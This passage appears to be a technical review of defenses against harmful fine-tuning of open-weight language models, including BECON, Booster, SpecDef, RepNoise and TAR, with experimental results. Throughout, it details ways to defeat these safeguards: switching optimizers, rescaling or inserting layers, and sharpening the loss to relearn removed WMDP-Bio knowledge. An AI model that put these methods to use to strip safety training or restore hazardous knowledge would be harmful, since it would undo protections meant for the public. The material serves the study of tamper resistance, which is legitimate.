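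The main experiments divide 16 examples into four groups, so the estimate has at most four nonzero singular values. Because the training changes millions of weights, the estimate provides very little information about the flattest directions of the full Hessian.

The implementation also departs from the theory by using the actual harmful answers as labels instead of drawing labels from the model. This takes less compute and is deterministic, but it makes the curvature estimate less reliable. For the two-answer prompt at $z = 5$, the squared gradient for the harmful answer is 0.987 while the true curvature is 0.0066, so the estimate is about 148 times too large. With labels drawn from the model, it would be right on average. Nguyen and colleagues tested both versions on Llama-2-7B and found that the share of harmful answers differed by at most 1.7 points, so the choice of labels mattered little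 for the result.

The full objective is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{align}} + \lambda_1\mathcal{L}_{\text{plateau}} + \lambda_2\min_k\|g_k\|^2 - \lambda_3\max_k\|g_k\|^2$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{align}}$ is the safety loss and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{plateau}}$ the weighted one-step penalty. The gradient of $\|g_k\|^2$ is $2Hg_k$, with $H$ the Hessian of that group's loss. BECON approximates it by computing the group's gradient again at slightly shifted weights, and it does this only for the groups with the largest and smallest gradients.

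### Whether the two aims conflict

The last term increases the largest group gradient, while the plateau penalty reduces the gradient of the whole batch. Since the implementation uses harmful answers as labels, both terms act on the gradients that the attacker will follow. They are compatible only if the group gradients largely cancel. For example, four groups with gradients (3, 0), (−1, 0), (−1, 0) and (−1, 0) have an average gradient of zero, but the largest squared gradient is nine times the smallest. An attacker who trained only on examples like those in the first group would still find a steep slope.

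In their appendix, Nguyen and colleagues examine whether the protection comes only from smaller harmful gradients by tracking the curvature of one small LoRA module in Qwen3-0.6B during immunization. The smallest singular value fell and the largest rose, so the training did not simply shrink them all. This suggests that the two aims can coexist in that module, but it doesn't establish how the whole model behaves. The loss coefficients in the main experiments also favor the plateau, with $\lambda_1 = 5$ and $\lambda_2 = \lambda_3 = 0.1$.

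More evidence comes from training with each part alone.

### Harmful examples mixed into ordinary data

In the main experiment, a customer of a fine-tuning service uploads 1,000 examples, of which 200 are harmful questions with harmful answers from BeaverTails. The other 800 come from a harmless task, either GSM8K (school mathematics), SST2 (judging whether a film review is positive) or AGNEWS (sorting news articles by topic). The service trains a LoRA correction for 20 passes over the data at a learning rate of $10^{-5}$. Afterwards the model answers 699 malicious questions, and the harmful score is the percentage of answers that a classifier flags as unsafe.

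Nguyen and colleagues found that the collections used in earlier work overlapped between immunization, attack and evaluation, so they built three separate ones. The results for Llama-2-7B are averages over three runs:

| Training before the attack | Harmful score, SST2 | Harmful score, AGNEWS | Harmful score, GSM8K | GSM8K accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain safety training | 36.29 | 34.57 | 23.94 | 10.90% |
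| With condition-number terms | 12.49 | 13.59 | 20.13 | 15.00% |
| With plateau term | 13.07 | 15.93 | 10.40 | 15.07% |
| Booster | 14.31 | 15.88 | 9.06 | 16.27% |
| BECON (both) | 11.16 | 13.59 | 3.72 | 15.43% |

On GSM8K with Llama-2, the condition-number terms alone barely reduce the harmful score, and the plateau term alone reduces it much more. Together they reduce it by 20.22 points, more than the sum of their separate effects. Nguyen and colleagues cite this as evidence that both are necessary, but the condition-number terms have less effect in this setting than in any other. On the other two tasks, they slightly outperform the plateau term, and using both kinds of term together adds little or nothing.

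The condition-number terms alone reduced the harmful score in all twelve combinations of four models and three tasks. Adding the plateau term lowered it further in ten, made no difference in one, and raised it in one, from 3.05 to 4.77 on Qwen3-4B with GSM8K. The two parts therefore rarely conflict in practice. It is less clear whether the condition-number terms work by changing the condition number, since they act directly on the sizes of harmful gradients. A version of Zheng and colleagues' regularizers adapted to language models gave no protection, with a harmful score of 27.75 on GSM8K.

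Some of the smaller differences are probably noise. In a separate comparison with Booster, the plateau term alone scored 8.92 on GSM8K instead of 10.40. Booster and the plateau term are nearly the same method, and their results are also close. Antibody's alignment stage, which also flattens the harmful loss, scored 10.87.

BECON kept its advantage when the customer uploaded more harmful data. When 25 percent of the data was harmful, its harmful score on GSM8K was 7.06, compared with 13.49 for Booster and 27.85 for plain safety training. BECON also scored lower than plain safety training, 2.48 to 11.30, when harmful examples from a different collection, PureBad, made up 10 percent of the data.

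In all these tests, the attacker chooses only the data, while the service sets the learning rate and the number of passes. An attacker who has the weights can choose both.

### Relearning on Zephyr-7B

Nguyen and colleagues also added BECON's penalties to negative preference optimization (NPO), an unlearning method that trains a model to give unwanted text a lower probability than a reference copy of the model does. They used the combination to remove the knowledge that WMDP-Bio tests from the 7-billion-weight language model Zephyr-7B-beta, and then fine-tuned the model on some of the removed material.

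After unlearning with NPO alone, the model scored about 26 percent, close to guessing. Three passes of relearning brought it back to 51 percent. With BECON's penalties added, it still scored 26 percent after the same relearning. In a separate test that varied the amount of data, relearning on 60 examples raised the score to 63 percent with NPO alone and to 36 percent with the penalties.

The defended model had thus begun to recover the knowledge, but much more slowly. The attack was also small, with only 15 updates (one pass over 60 examples, four per update) at a single learning rate of $10^{-5}$. The curvature estimate was even rougher than in the main experiments, since each batch of four examples was split into just two groups. The experiment didn't test the plateau term alone, so the results don't show which part of BECON slowed the recovery.

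### Costs for honest users

BECON reduces some of the model's abilities. Nguyen and colleagues compared an immunized Llama-2-7B with the model before immunization, using one run:

| Test | Before | After BECON |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 45.66% | 45.14% |
| Avoiding common falsehoods (TruthfulQA) | 38.94% | 42.54% |
| Science questions (ARC-Easy) | 76.30% | 71.74% |
| Commonsense completion (HellaSwag) | 58.96% | 55.26% |
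| After fine-tuning on SST2 | 93.90% | 93.50% |
| After fine-tuning on AGNEWS | 84.10% | 88.47% |
| After fine-tuning on GSM8K | 18.17% | 15.97% |

BECON's drop of four or five points on science and commonsense questions is noticeable, whereas SpecDef changed no benchmark by more than one point. But people can still fine-tune the BECON model for harmless purposes, which SpecDef prevents. BECON's loss of about two points on GSM8K also seems mild compared with the effect of ordinary safety training. In the mixed-data experiments, a model with ordinary safety training reached only 12.23 percent after fine-tuning on clean mathematics data.

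Immunizing a model with BECON took 5.7 hours, compared with 2.6 hours for RepNoise and 2.7 hours for TAR, which trains a model against simulated fine-tuning attacks. BECON used less memory, at 60 GB compared with 87 GB for RepNoise and 78 GB for TAR. The developer runs immunization only once, before release.

### Looking several steps ahead

All of these penalties are computed over only one step of harmful fine-tuning, and a model that resists the first step may not resist later ones. *Model Immunization by Trapping Harmful Finetuning*, the 2025 workshop paper that returned to traps because ill-conditioning may not last, simulates several harmful steps and penalizes the model if the loss falls further than its local geometry would predict.

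The paper also introduces Relative Fine-Tuning Deviation, a measure of how well protection lasts that is based on the outcome of fine-tuning rather than the Hessian. The trap method scored better on this measure than defenses based only on curvature, across several models and datasets. Simulating more steps addresses a weakness of Booster and BECON, but an attacker can still train for longer than the simulation.

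### What earlier defenses change in the weights

Rosati and colleagues examined whether earlier defenses work by unintentionally increasing curvature. They measured the singular values of the weight matrices in versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct treated with RepNoise, TAR, NPO and several other methods. The values closely matched those of the original model, and none were unusually small or as large as those SpecDef creates.

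The defended models often started with larger gradients than the original model. But in successful runs with RepNoise, NPO and GradDiff, another unlearning method, the gradients then shrank and the loss stopped falling. Rosati and colleagues suggest that the activations for the harmful data line up with directions that the weight matrices barely stretch. This would make the loss flat for that data while leaving the singular values unchanged. They add that this flatness can slow an attacker when other directions are steep enough to keep the learning rate low.

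This kind of flatness is fragile because an attacker can apply SpecDef too, with a small multiplier, before training. In the scalar example with a target output of 3, a multiplier of 10 changes the gradient in $c$ from −2 to −20, and each unit of change in $c$ moves the output ten times as far. A step in $c$ at the same learning rate therefore moves the output 100 times as far. The same effect sped up the attack on RepNoise.

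Rosati and colleagues tried this by applying SpecDef to 20 layers of each defended model with a multiplier of only 10. Without SpecDef, relearning had not reached 60 percent on WMDP-Bio after 510 steps against any of the seven defenses tested. With it, the attack passed 60 percent in about 26 steps against RepNoise and 73 against NPO. The attack was less effective against TAR, where the average score was 51 percent and at least one run diverged.

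The undefended model also learned faster with the multiplier, reaching 60 percent in 20 steps instead of 100. The multiplier therefore acts partly like a higher learning rate, and doesn't isolate the alignment that Rosati and colleagues propose as the cause. They tested one other explanation, that the defenses make the gradients noisy, by using larger batches and averaging gradients over more examples. This did little to weaken most of the defenses.

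Booster, Antibody and BECON were not among the seven. BECON tries to raise the largest curvature, which might make this attack harder because a model already close to the limit of stability would tolerate less sharpening before training diverges. But an attacker who can rescale weights to increase curvature can also rescale them to reduce whatever curvature BECON has added.

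## Testing with adaptive and curvature-aware optimizers

The step counts for bowl-shaped losses mostly assume plain gradient descent. But attackers usually train with AdamW, a common version of Adam, and can switch to other optimizers that adjust the step size for each weight or direction. High curvature that stops plain gradient descent may not stop these optimizers.

### What each optimizer does to a step

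Momentum adds a fraction of the previous step to the current one. Across a narrow valley, successive steps point in opposite directions and partly cancel, while along the valley floor they add up. In the bowl with curvatures 100 and 1, momentum with the best constant settings reduces the shallow error to 1 percent in 33 steps, while gradient descent at its best constant rate needs 230. With curvatures of 10,000 and 1, the counts are about 330 and 23,000. Ill-conditioning still slows momentum, but the step count grows only with the square root of the condition number.

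Adam keeps a running average of each weight's gradient and another of the squared gradient, and divides the first by the square root of the second, so its first steps move every weight by about the learning rate. At (1, 1) in the bowl the gradient is (100, 1), but Adam moves both weights by the same amount, straight toward the bottom.

AdaHessian and Sophia both estimate the diagonal entries of the Hessian, which are the curvatures along each weight, and take smaller steps where the curvature is larger. AdaHessian estimates these entries by multiplying the Hessian by random vectors of 1s and −1s, which doesn't require computing the full matrix. Sophia estimates them from gradients for labels drawn from the model's own predictions, and also caps the step for each weight.

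If the curvature estimates are exact, dividing the bowl's gradient $(100x,\ y)$ by the curvatures 100 and 1 gives $(x,\ y)$, and a single step at a learning rate of 1 reaches the bottom. One step is still enough if the steep curvature is raised to 10,000 or a million. The same division reduces the condition number from 16 to 1 in the two-input immunization example, where the harmful Hessian is diag(16, 1).

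### The bowl turned by 45 degrees

This works only because the axes of the bowl match the coordinates. After a rotation by 45 degrees, the Hessian is

$$\begin{pmatrix} 50.5 & 49.5 \\ 49.5 & 50.5 \end{pmatrix}$$

The curvatures are still 100 and 1, but now they lie along the directions (1, 1) and (1, −1). Both diagonal entries of the Hessian are 50.5, so dividing by them scales both weights equally and leaves the condition number at 100. This is the same as plain gradient descent with a rate of 1/50.5, or 2/101, which is the best constant rate, so it takes the same 230 steps.

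Adam has the same difficulty. At (1, 0) the gradient is (50.5, 49.5), and Adam's first step decreases both weights by the same amount. That step lies entirely along the steep direction, so it makes no progress in the shallow one.

SpecDef creates this rotated kind of ill-conditioning. An example is the earlier 2 by 2 matrix with singular values $\alpha$ and 1 and axes at 45 degrees. If the error is squared and the inputs vary equally in every direction, each row of the inserted layer has a Hessian with curvatures $\alpha^2$ and 1. Both diagonal entries are $(\alpha^2+1)/2$, so scaling each weight separately does not reduce the condition number, which is one million for $\alpha$ = 1,000.

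*Preconditioning Benefits of Spectral Orthogonalization in Muon* (2026) proves a lower bound for SignGD, which moves every weight by the same amount according to the sign of its gradient, much as Adam does in its first step. For any learning rate schedule that never increases, there is a dataset and a starting point from which SignGD takes at least $(\kappa - 1)/4$ steps to get close to the solution, where $\kappa$ is the condition number. For a condition number of 10,000, that is about 2,500 steps. A defender needs lower bounds like this one, but it covers only a worst case in a simplified one-layer linear transformer.

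### Muon works on whole matrices

Muon treats the gradient of a weight matrix as a matrix instead of a list of separate numbers. *A Note on the Convergence of Muon and Further* (Li and Hong, 2025) describes its step as momentum followed by orthogonalization. If the averaged gradient has the singular value decomposition $U S V^\top$, Muon drops $S$ and moves the weights by $-\eta\,U V^\top$. Every singular direction of the averaged gradient gets a step of the same size, whatever its singular value.

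Suppose the weights form a 2 by 2 matrix, and the loss is the sum of the rotated bowl over its two columns. If the weights start at the identity matrix, the gradient equals the Hessian above. Adam's first step lowers all four entries by the same amount, which moves the weights only in the steep direction. Muon changes the gradient's singular values from 100 and 1 to 1 and 1. The result is the identity matrix, so Muon's step moves the weights straight toward the minimum at zero.

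*Mousse* (2026) attributes the difference to how each method measures the length of a step. Gradient descent limits the ordinary length, Adam roughly limits the largest change in any one weight, and Muon limits how much the change can stretch a vector. Muon's advantage depends on the gradient having several singular directions. If the weights form a single column, as in the original bowl, the gradient has just one singular value, so Muon only sets the length of the step.

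In the one-layer transformer experiments of *Preconditioning Benefits of Spectral Orthogonalization in Muon*, Muon converged to machine precision within a few hundred steps at every condition number from 1 to 625. SignGD and gradient descent became much slower as the condition number grew.

Muon doesn't always outperform other optimizers on ill-conditioned problems, though. *Insights on Muon from Simple Quadratics* (2026) compared it with gradient descent on quadratic losses whose curvatures ranged from 0.001 to 10, a condition number of 10,000, and varied only how the curvatures were distributed within that range. Muon was faster for some distributions and slower for others. *Reassessing Muon for Matrix Factorization* (2026) used the same range and found that AdamW performed well when the curvatures were heavy-tailed or clustered, while Muon did worse on most distributions. A defender therefore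 can't predict from the condition number alone which optimizer will overcome the defense. SpecDef produces many flat directions and a few extremely steep ones, which resembles the heavy-tailed case, but results on small factorization problems may not carry over to a language model.

### SpecDef against Sophia, AdaHessian and Muon

Rosati and colleagues tested all three optimizers, which they call curvature-aware, on the relearning attack against a Llama-3.1-8B model unlearned with ELM. They used SpecDef's default settings. Each entry gives the average number of steps before a run passed 60 percent on WMDP-Bio, diverged or reached the step limit, followed by the average final score over three runs.

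| Optimizer and learning rates | Multiplier $\alpha$ | Lowest rate | Middle rate | Highest rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sophia: $5 \times 10^{-6}$, $10^{-5}$, $2 \times 10^{-5}$ | none | 36 (63%) | 60 (63%) | 36 (58%), some diverged |
| | 1,000 | 13 (25%), all diverged | 13 (21%), all diverged | 10 (19%), all diverged |
| AdaHessian: $10^{-6}$, $3 \times 10^{-6}$, $5 \times 10^{-6}$ | none | 126 (62%) | 60 (64%) | 66 (66%) |
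| | 1,000 | 153 (47%), some diverged | 30 (31%), all diverged | 20 (22%), all diverged |
| | 10,000 | 13 (19%), all diverged | 10 (23%), all diverged | 10 (22%), all diverged |
| Muon: $10^{-5}$, $2 \times 10^{-5}$, $5 \times 10^{-5}$ | none | 765 (29%) | 765 (43%) | 316 (61%) |
| | 1,000 | 335 (53%) | 305 (54%) | 140 (62%) |
| | 10,000 | 308 (50%), some diverged | 83 (48%), all diverged | 36 (41%), all diverged |
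| | 100,000 | 23 (40%), all diverged | 20 (37%), all diverged | 13 (33%), all diverged |

Muon was the most successful optimizer against SpecDef, and Sophia was the least. At a multiplier of $\alpha$ = 1,000, no Muon run diverged, while in the same attack with AdamW, every run at a learning rate of $5 \times 10^{-6}$ or higher did. Rosati and colleagues conclude that none of the three optimizers gets around SpecDef when $\alpha$ is large enough.

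The evidence for this is thin because the experiments covered only three learning rates per optimizer. Sophia's highest rate broke some runs without the defense, and with the defense even its lowest rate was too high. An attacker would obviously try a lower rate next, which the experiments did not test. Muon's two lower rates were too low for even the undefended model to reach the target within 765 steps, so a failure at those rates is little evidence that SpecDef works.

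The Muon runs diverged when the product of $\alpha$ and the learning rate was large. No run diverged when the product was 0.05 or less, at least one did at 0.1, and all did from 0.2 upward. If this pattern held at lower learning rates, an attacker facing $\alpha$ = 100,000 could keep training stable by running Muon at a learning rate of $5 \times 10^{-7}$. The model might not learn much at that rate, since the weights outside the altered layers would hardly move, but testing it could show whether SpecDef actually slows Muon.

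A diverged run may also still be useful to an attacker, because a run counts as diverged once its perplexity doubles. At $\alpha$ = 10,000 and the middle learning rate, the Muon runs' average score on WMDP-Bio had risen from 20 to 48 percent by the time they stopped. An attacker might accept worse prose from a model that has regained much of the removed knowledge, or try to repair its fluency by training it on ordinary text.

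The team that designed SpecDef ran all of these tests. They published unfavorable results, including the cases where SpecDef helped the attacker, but an outside team trying to break the defense would have more reason to keep tuning an attack that failed at first.

### Why a moderate multiplier can help the attacker

SpecDef with $\alpha$ = 1,000 made Muon faster at all three learning rates. At the lowest rate, the undefended model scored 29 percent after 765 steps, while the defended one averaged 53 percent after a mean of 335 steps. The standard deviation of 375 steps is consistent with two runs finishing in about 120 steps and one running to the limit.

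The same effect sped up the attack on RepNoise. Rosati and colleagues attribute it to larger gradients, but Adam and Muon largely cancel the size of the gradient. Their progress therefore depends on how far the output moves when a weight changes by a fixed amount.

In the scalar example, the output is $c \cdot a$. Suppose an optimizer moves each weight by $10^{-5}$ per step and the attacker wants to raise the output from 2 to 3. With $a = 2$ and $c = 1$, this takes roughly 30,000 steps. After rescaling to $a = 2000$ and $c = 0.001$, each step changes the output by about 0.02, so the attacker needs only about 50 steps. If $a$ is rescaled to 2 million, a single step changes the output by about 20 and far overshoots the target.

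### Whether better curvature estimates would defeat SpecDef

Rosati and colleagues investigated why curvature-aware methods fail by using the toy classifier whose full Hessian they had computed. It has three layers, with eight units in each hidden layer, and learns to tell which of two intertwined spirals a point belongs to. They tuned six optimizers separately with and without SpecDef and averaged the results over five runs of 1,000 passes. The optimizers were Adam, AdaHessian, Newton's method, a cubic version of Newton's method that penalizes long steps, natural gradient, and KFAC. Newton's method uses the full Hessian. Natural gradient uses the Fisher matrix instead, and KFAC approximates that matrix one layer at a time.

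| Optimizer | Best learning rate before and after SpecDef | Accuracy before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Adam | $10^{-2}$ to $10^{-7}$ | 80.6% to 64.8% |
| AdaHessian | $10^{-3}$ to $10^{-4}$ | 79.5% to 64.8% |
| KFAC | $10^{-3}$ to $10^{-4}$ | 83.5% to 61.6% |
| Cubic Newton | $10^{-1}$ to $10^{-4}$ | 74.8% to 64.2% |
| Newton | $10^{-2}$ to $10^{-6}$ | 62.5% to 62.1% |
| Natural gradient | $10^{-2}$ to $10^{-8}$ | 62.4% to 58.9% |

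After SpecDef, no optimizer exceeded 65 percent. The strongest new curvature lay in off-diagonal blocks of the Hessian, which describe how the slope in one layer's weights changes when another layer's weights move. AdaHessian and Sophia estimate only the diagonal, and KFAC treats each layer separately, so all three omit these blocks. Rosati and colleagues attribute the result to this approximation error. The rotated bowl is a two-weight example of the same effect.

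The results for Newton's method and natural gradient add little, because neither learned the task well even without SpecDef. The tuning may also have put the optimizers at a disadvantage. Rosati and colleagues say they chose the settings for the defended network with a multiplier of $\alpha$ = 100,000, but they give 10,000 as the default for the experiment. If they used different multipliers for tuning and testing, the chosen learning rates were probably too low for the test.

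They also argue that even perfect knowledge of the Hessian would not be enough. Newton's method multiplies the gradient by the inverse of the Hessian:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \left[\nabla^2 \mathcal{L}(\theta_t)\right]^{-1} \nabla \mathcal{L}(\theta_t)$$

On a quadratic bowl, it reaches the bottom in one step, whatever the condition number and however the bowl is rotated. On other losses the Hessian changes along the way. Let $L_2$ be an upper limit on how fast it changes, $\mu$ the smallest curvature at the minimum and $e_t$ the distance to the minimum. Within a distance $\rho < \mu/L_2$ of the minimum,

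$$e_{t+1} \;\le\; \frac{L_2}{2(\mu - L_2\rho)}\,e_t^2$$

A larger $L_2$ weakens this guarantee and shrinks the region where it holds. Rosati and colleagues argue that SpecDef often raises $L_2$ and so slows even exact Newton steps.

The scalar example contradicts this. With a target output of 3, one exact Newton step from $a = 2$ and $c = 1$ raises the output from 2 to 3.56, and the next brings it to 3.06. Starting from $a = 2000$ and $c = 0.001$ gives exactly the same outputs. This holds beyond the scalar case because a model with SpecDef differs from one with an unaltered identity layer in the same place only by a linear change of coordinates on the weights, and exact Newton steps adjust to any such change. $L_2$ may well increase, but the distances in the bound change too, and the model's outputs follow the same path.

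The argument about $L_2$ also has a gap, because the lower bound that Rosati and colleagues derive for the third derivatives depends on the smallest singular value of a factor containing the weights, while SpecDef enlarges the largest ones. They acknowledge that the bound can become vacuous. In their numerical check, they scale a different factor, which contains only slopes of the activations, so they don't test the effect of changing a weight matrix.

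Nobody can invert the Hessian of a model with 8 billion weights, so exact Newton steps are not a practical attack. The toy experiments also used damping, which keeps steps short by adding a constant to every curvature. This breaks the equivalence between the two models. Still, if SpecDef resists curvature-aware optimizers because they approximate the Hessian poorly, an approximation that captures the altered directions could weaken the defense.

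For Muon, Rosati and colleagues rely on a bound from Li and Hong. Leaving out terms for the noise in the gradients, the average gradient over $T$ steps is at most of the order of

$$\sqrt{\frac{nRL}{T}}$$

where $n$ is the smaller dimension of the weight matrix and $R$ is the gap between the starting loss and the lowest possible loss. If SpecDef raises $L$ by a factor of 10,000, the bound needs 10,000 times as many steps to reach the same level. Like the counts for gradient descent, however, it gives a number of steps that is enough, and Muon may need far fewer. The runs at $\alpha$ = 1,000, where Muon became faster, show how poorly it can predict actual training.

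### Earlier defenses against the same optimizers

Rosati and colleagues also tested the three optimizers against six earlier defenses: RepNoise, TAR, NPO, GradDiff, and two methods that disrupt a model's internal representations of unwanted content, RMU and RR. They report that these defenses were very easy to undo compared with SpecDef.

Sophia's results support the claim best. At its lowest learning rate, Sophia passed 60 percent on WMDP-Bio against all six defenses in 36 to 86 steps, compared with 26 steps on the undefended model. At its middle learning rate, AdaHessian reached 60 percent against five of the defenses in 55 to 313 steps, but every run against TAR diverged. Muon did poorly. At its two lower learning rates, it failed against every defense, though it usually failed on the undefended model too. At its highest learning rate, it reached 60 percent on average only against RepNoise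 and RR, after about 400 steps.

Sophia's success may have little to do with curvature. AdamW at the same learning rate of $5 \times 10^{-6}$ needed about as many steps against RepNoise, RMU, NPO and RR, and Sophia was clearly faster only against TAR and GradDiff. AdaHessian's results against RepNoise are stronger evidence that curvature matters. At a learning rate of $10^{-6}$, AdaHessian reached the target in 65 steps, fewer than the 146 it needed on the undefended model, while AdamW had not reached it after 510. This supports the explanation that RepNoise makes the harmful loss flat in certain directions, where AdaHessian takes larger steps.

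### AdamW as the main test of BECON

Nguyen and colleagues also attacked BECON as someone who has the weights would, by fine-tuning the model on harmful data. In most of these attacks they used LoRA with AdamW, and they ran each setting with one random seed. LoRA with AdamW is a realistic choice for an attacker following a standard recipe, but BECON's theory assumes plain gradient descent on the full dataset.

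On the plateau, a small step of gradient descent lowers the loss by about $\eta\|\nabla h\|^2$, so making every gradient entry ten times smaller cuts the progress by a factor of 100. An optimizer that moves each weight by a fixed amount $\eta$ lowers the loss by about $\eta$ times the sum of the absolute gradient entries, so its progress falls only by a factor of 10. Its steps also don't shrink on the plateau, so it can sooner reach a region where the harmful loss is steep. AdamW behaves roughly like this when the gradients point consistently in one direction, so the mechanism in the theory can't fully explain whatever protection BECON gives against AdamW.

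Sophia would be a natural optimizer to test next. Nguyen and colleagues took the idea for BECON's curvature estimate from Sophia, so the attacker's optimizer would use much the same information as the defense. Sophia would take longer steps, up to its cap, for weights whose estimated curvature BECON had reduced, and shorter steps where BECON had increased it. But if the steep and shallow directions mix many weights, as in the rotated bowl, Sophia would have less of an advantage.

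## Judging what remains against an informed attacker

In most of the tests so far, the attacker changed his optimizer or learning rate but trained the weights as released. An informed attacker suspects that the developer has manipulated the curvature and can rewrite the weights before training, just as the developer did before release. Rosati and colleagues prove two theorems about this contest and conclude from them that slowing convergence, including by their own method, SpecDef, can't give a security guarantee for open weights.

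### Only the weights can raise curvature without limit

The first theorem concerns a defender who wants to rewrite a network so that it gives the same outputs but has a sharpness above any number he chooses. The network's second derivatives depend on the input data, the derivatives of the activations, and the weight matrices. Rosati and colleagues assume that the inputs have a maximum length and that the activations have slopes of at most about 1, with similar limits on their higher derivatives. The data and the activations can then contribute only a limited amount of curvature, so unlimited control over sharpness has to come from the weights.

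A network with two weights shows why. Let the output be $f = c\,\phi(ax)$, with inputs between −1 and 1. Its second derivatives are

$$\frac{\partial^2 f}{\partial a\,\partial c} = x\,\phi'(ax), \qquad \frac{\partial^2 f}{\partial a^2} = c\,x^2\,\phi''(ax), \qquad \frac{\partial^2 f}{\partial c^2} = 0$$

If $\phi'$ and $\phi''$ are at most 1 in absolute value, the sharpness of the output is at most $|c| + 1$ regardless of the data and the activation, and only a larger $|c|$ can raise this limit.

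The assumptions are mild for ordinary networks, since pixel values and token embeddings are bounded, but the limits need not be small. A normalization layer divides its input by a standard deviation, with a small constant added to the variance to avoid dividing by zero. If that constant is 0.00001, the slope can reach about 316. A defender who needs only a fixed increase in curvature might therefore get it without changing the weight matrices, and the theorem wouldn't rule that out.

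It also covers only defenses that raise the largest curvature. Reducing the curvature in the bowl's shallow direction from 1 to 0.01 made training take a hundred times as long without changing the largest curvature.

### A cost that grows with the logarithm of the multiplier

Let $M$ be the largest singular value among the network's $n$ weight matrices. In their second theorem, Rosati and colleagues prove that an attacker can reduce this value to $M^{1/k}$, without changing the outputs, by adding at most $(k-1)n$ linear layers. If the matrices are of similar size, the model becomes about $k$ times as large.

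Suppose training works again once no singular value exceeds $r$. The attacker then needs

$$k = \frac{\ln M}{\ln r}$$

rounded up to a whole number. With $r = 10$, a singular value of one million requires $k = 6$ and a singular value of one billion requires $k = 9$. The defender has made his multiplier a thousand times larger, and the attacker's model has grown by half.

Rounding also limits how far the defender can raise the multiplier. At $10^{16}$, the 2 by 2 matrix at 45 degrees loses a direction even when stored in 64-bit numbers. With $r = 10$, that multiplier would make the attacker's model about 16 times as large.

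This theorem gives an upper bound on the resources an attacker needs. It doesn't rule out attacks that need fewer, such as merging SpecDef's inserted layers back into their neighbors. Rosati and colleagues didn't try to disguise these layers, since the general attack would work even if they were hidden.

However, the theorem limits the singular values of the weights, while the attacker cares about the curvature of the loss. In the scalar example, the loss is steep because the inserted weight $c$ is only 0.001. If two weights of about 44.7 replaced the weight of 2,000, the largest weight would be 45 times smaller, but the sharpness would still be about 4 million. Evidence that the reversal restores training therefore has to come from experiments.

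### What the reversal cost in practice

Rosati and colleagues first tested it on Llama-3.1-8B with a single altered layer, using the relearning attack at a learning rate of $3 \times 10^{-5}$. At a multiplier of $10^5$, the attack passed 60 percent on WMDP-Bio with one added layer. It took two added layers at $10^6$ and three at $10^9$. In every case, training worked when the reduced value $\alpha^{1/k}$ was 316 or less and diverged when it was 1,000 or more. This fits the formula well, as the thousandfold increase from $10^6$ to $10^9$ required one more added layer.

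A harder test used SmolLM2, the 360-million-weight model, with every layer altered. Before any alteration, 10 steps of fine-tuning were enough to remove its refusals and bring the rate of harmful answers above 70 percent. The reported multiples are relative to the 876 million weights that the model had after SpecDef:

| Multiplier $\alpha$ | Size relative to the SpecDef model | Implied number of weights | Size relative to the original |
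|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | about 4 times | 3.5 billion | about 10 times |
| 1 million | about 6 times | 5.3 billion | about 15 times |
| 10 million | about 10 times | 8.8 billion | about 24 times |

With a fixed $r$, the formula predicts that the attacker's effort grows in the ratio 5 to 6 to 7, so the actual effort grew faster than the logarithm. Rosati and colleagues explain that one moderately large singular value does little harm, but many in a row multiply together and make the activations and gradients very large. The attacker therefore has to push each singular value lower. They also found that the added layers themselves made gradients explode, which happened only in this experiment.

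The figures for the largest multiplier don't quite agree. The paper gives a total of 4.99 billion weights, which is 5.7 times 876 million, and memory use also rises by a factor of 5.7, from 1.63 to 9.30 GB. The total leaves out some layers, but that doesn't clearly explain the difference. Both memory figures correspond to two bytes per weight, so they seem to cover only storing the model, and training it would take more memory.

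The time per step rose from 2.7 to 7.5 seconds, so an attack that still took 10 steps would last 75 seconds instead of 27. But in the scalar example, the attacker who accepted the higher curvature needed 18 million steps. A tenfold increase in size would matter more for a large model. One with a trillion weights would grow to 20 terabytes at 16 bits per weight, before counting the memory that training adds.

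### Defenses that change what the model computes

In their main text, Rosati and colleagues draw a much wider conclusion, that the attack applies to "any open-weight safety method maximizing convergence time for unsafe objectives." The theorems don't prove this, because a spectral reparameterization must by definition keep the model's outputs the same up to a small tolerance, and BECON trains the weights until the outputs change. The wider claim also relies on the earlier argument that traps and distance are poor options for the defender, which is a judgment from the literature and not a theorem. In an appendix on earlier defenses, they are more careful and grant that their framework "does not rule out these resistance methods as a class."

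An attacker can still apply the second theorem to a BECON model, because it holds for any network of the assumed form. But this may not help him, because lowering the largest singular values speeds up training only if they were slowing it down. The earlier defenses had ordinary singular values, so there was nothing to lower. Sharpening the loss defeated most of those defenses instead, but Rosati and colleagues didn't test that attack on BECON.

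Nguyen and colleagues read the result more narrowly, as showing that "purely spectral-based defenses" face fundamental limitations. They take this as support for adding a plateau to the condition number, but write that their defense, BECON, slows harmful fine-tuning and doesn't prevent it. After 100 passes over harmful data, BECON's harmful score was 52.50, close to 54.94 for TAR and 55.79 for RepNoise. They suggest that this reflects a limit shared by current open-weight defenses, and cite Rosati's paper. The similar scores do show that all three defenses eventually fail. But these attacks trained for longer without rewriting any weights, so they are not evidence for the theorem.

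A later paper led by Rosati, *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, takes part of the argument to methods that change what a model knows. The same function can be written with many different sets of weights, some of which train faster than others. Suppose a developer bases a guarantee on a quantity that is equal for all of them, such as the amount of harmful information in the model's outputs. The guarantee then has to hold for the fastest version too:

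$$B \;\le\; \inf_g \tau_g$$

where $B$ is the guaranteed number of steps and $\tau_g$ the number that the attack needs against version $g$. If one version resists for 10,000 steps and another for 30, no such quantity can guarantee more than 30. The guarantee is still worth having if even the fastest version is slow.

The paper tests this on Deep Ignorance, a pair of language models with 6.9 billion weights. One was pretrained on data from which its developers had filtered dangerous biology, and the other on unfiltered data. The attack was 293 updates of stochastic gradient descent on WMDP-Bio questions, repeated three times. In some runs, the attacker first rescaled the attention weights in a way that left the model's outputs unchanged.

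| Model | Accuracy on the attack's training questions | Accuracy on other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 68.9% | 60.0% |
| Filtered | 58.5% | 45.3% |
| Filtered, rewritten to train faster | 69.3% | 54.0% |
| Unfiltered, rewritten to train slower | 61.5% | 42.7% |

The rewrite removed the filtered model's disadvantage on the training questions. On the other questions it reduced the gap from about 15 points to 6, which is within the noise of three runs. The paper concludes that filtering may provide little or no tamper resistance once we account for the form of the weights. That conclusion is somewhat too strong, because the paper compares a sped-up filtered model with an unfiltered one in its original form. A rewrite might speed up the unfiltered model as well, so a fair comparison would use the fastest version of each.

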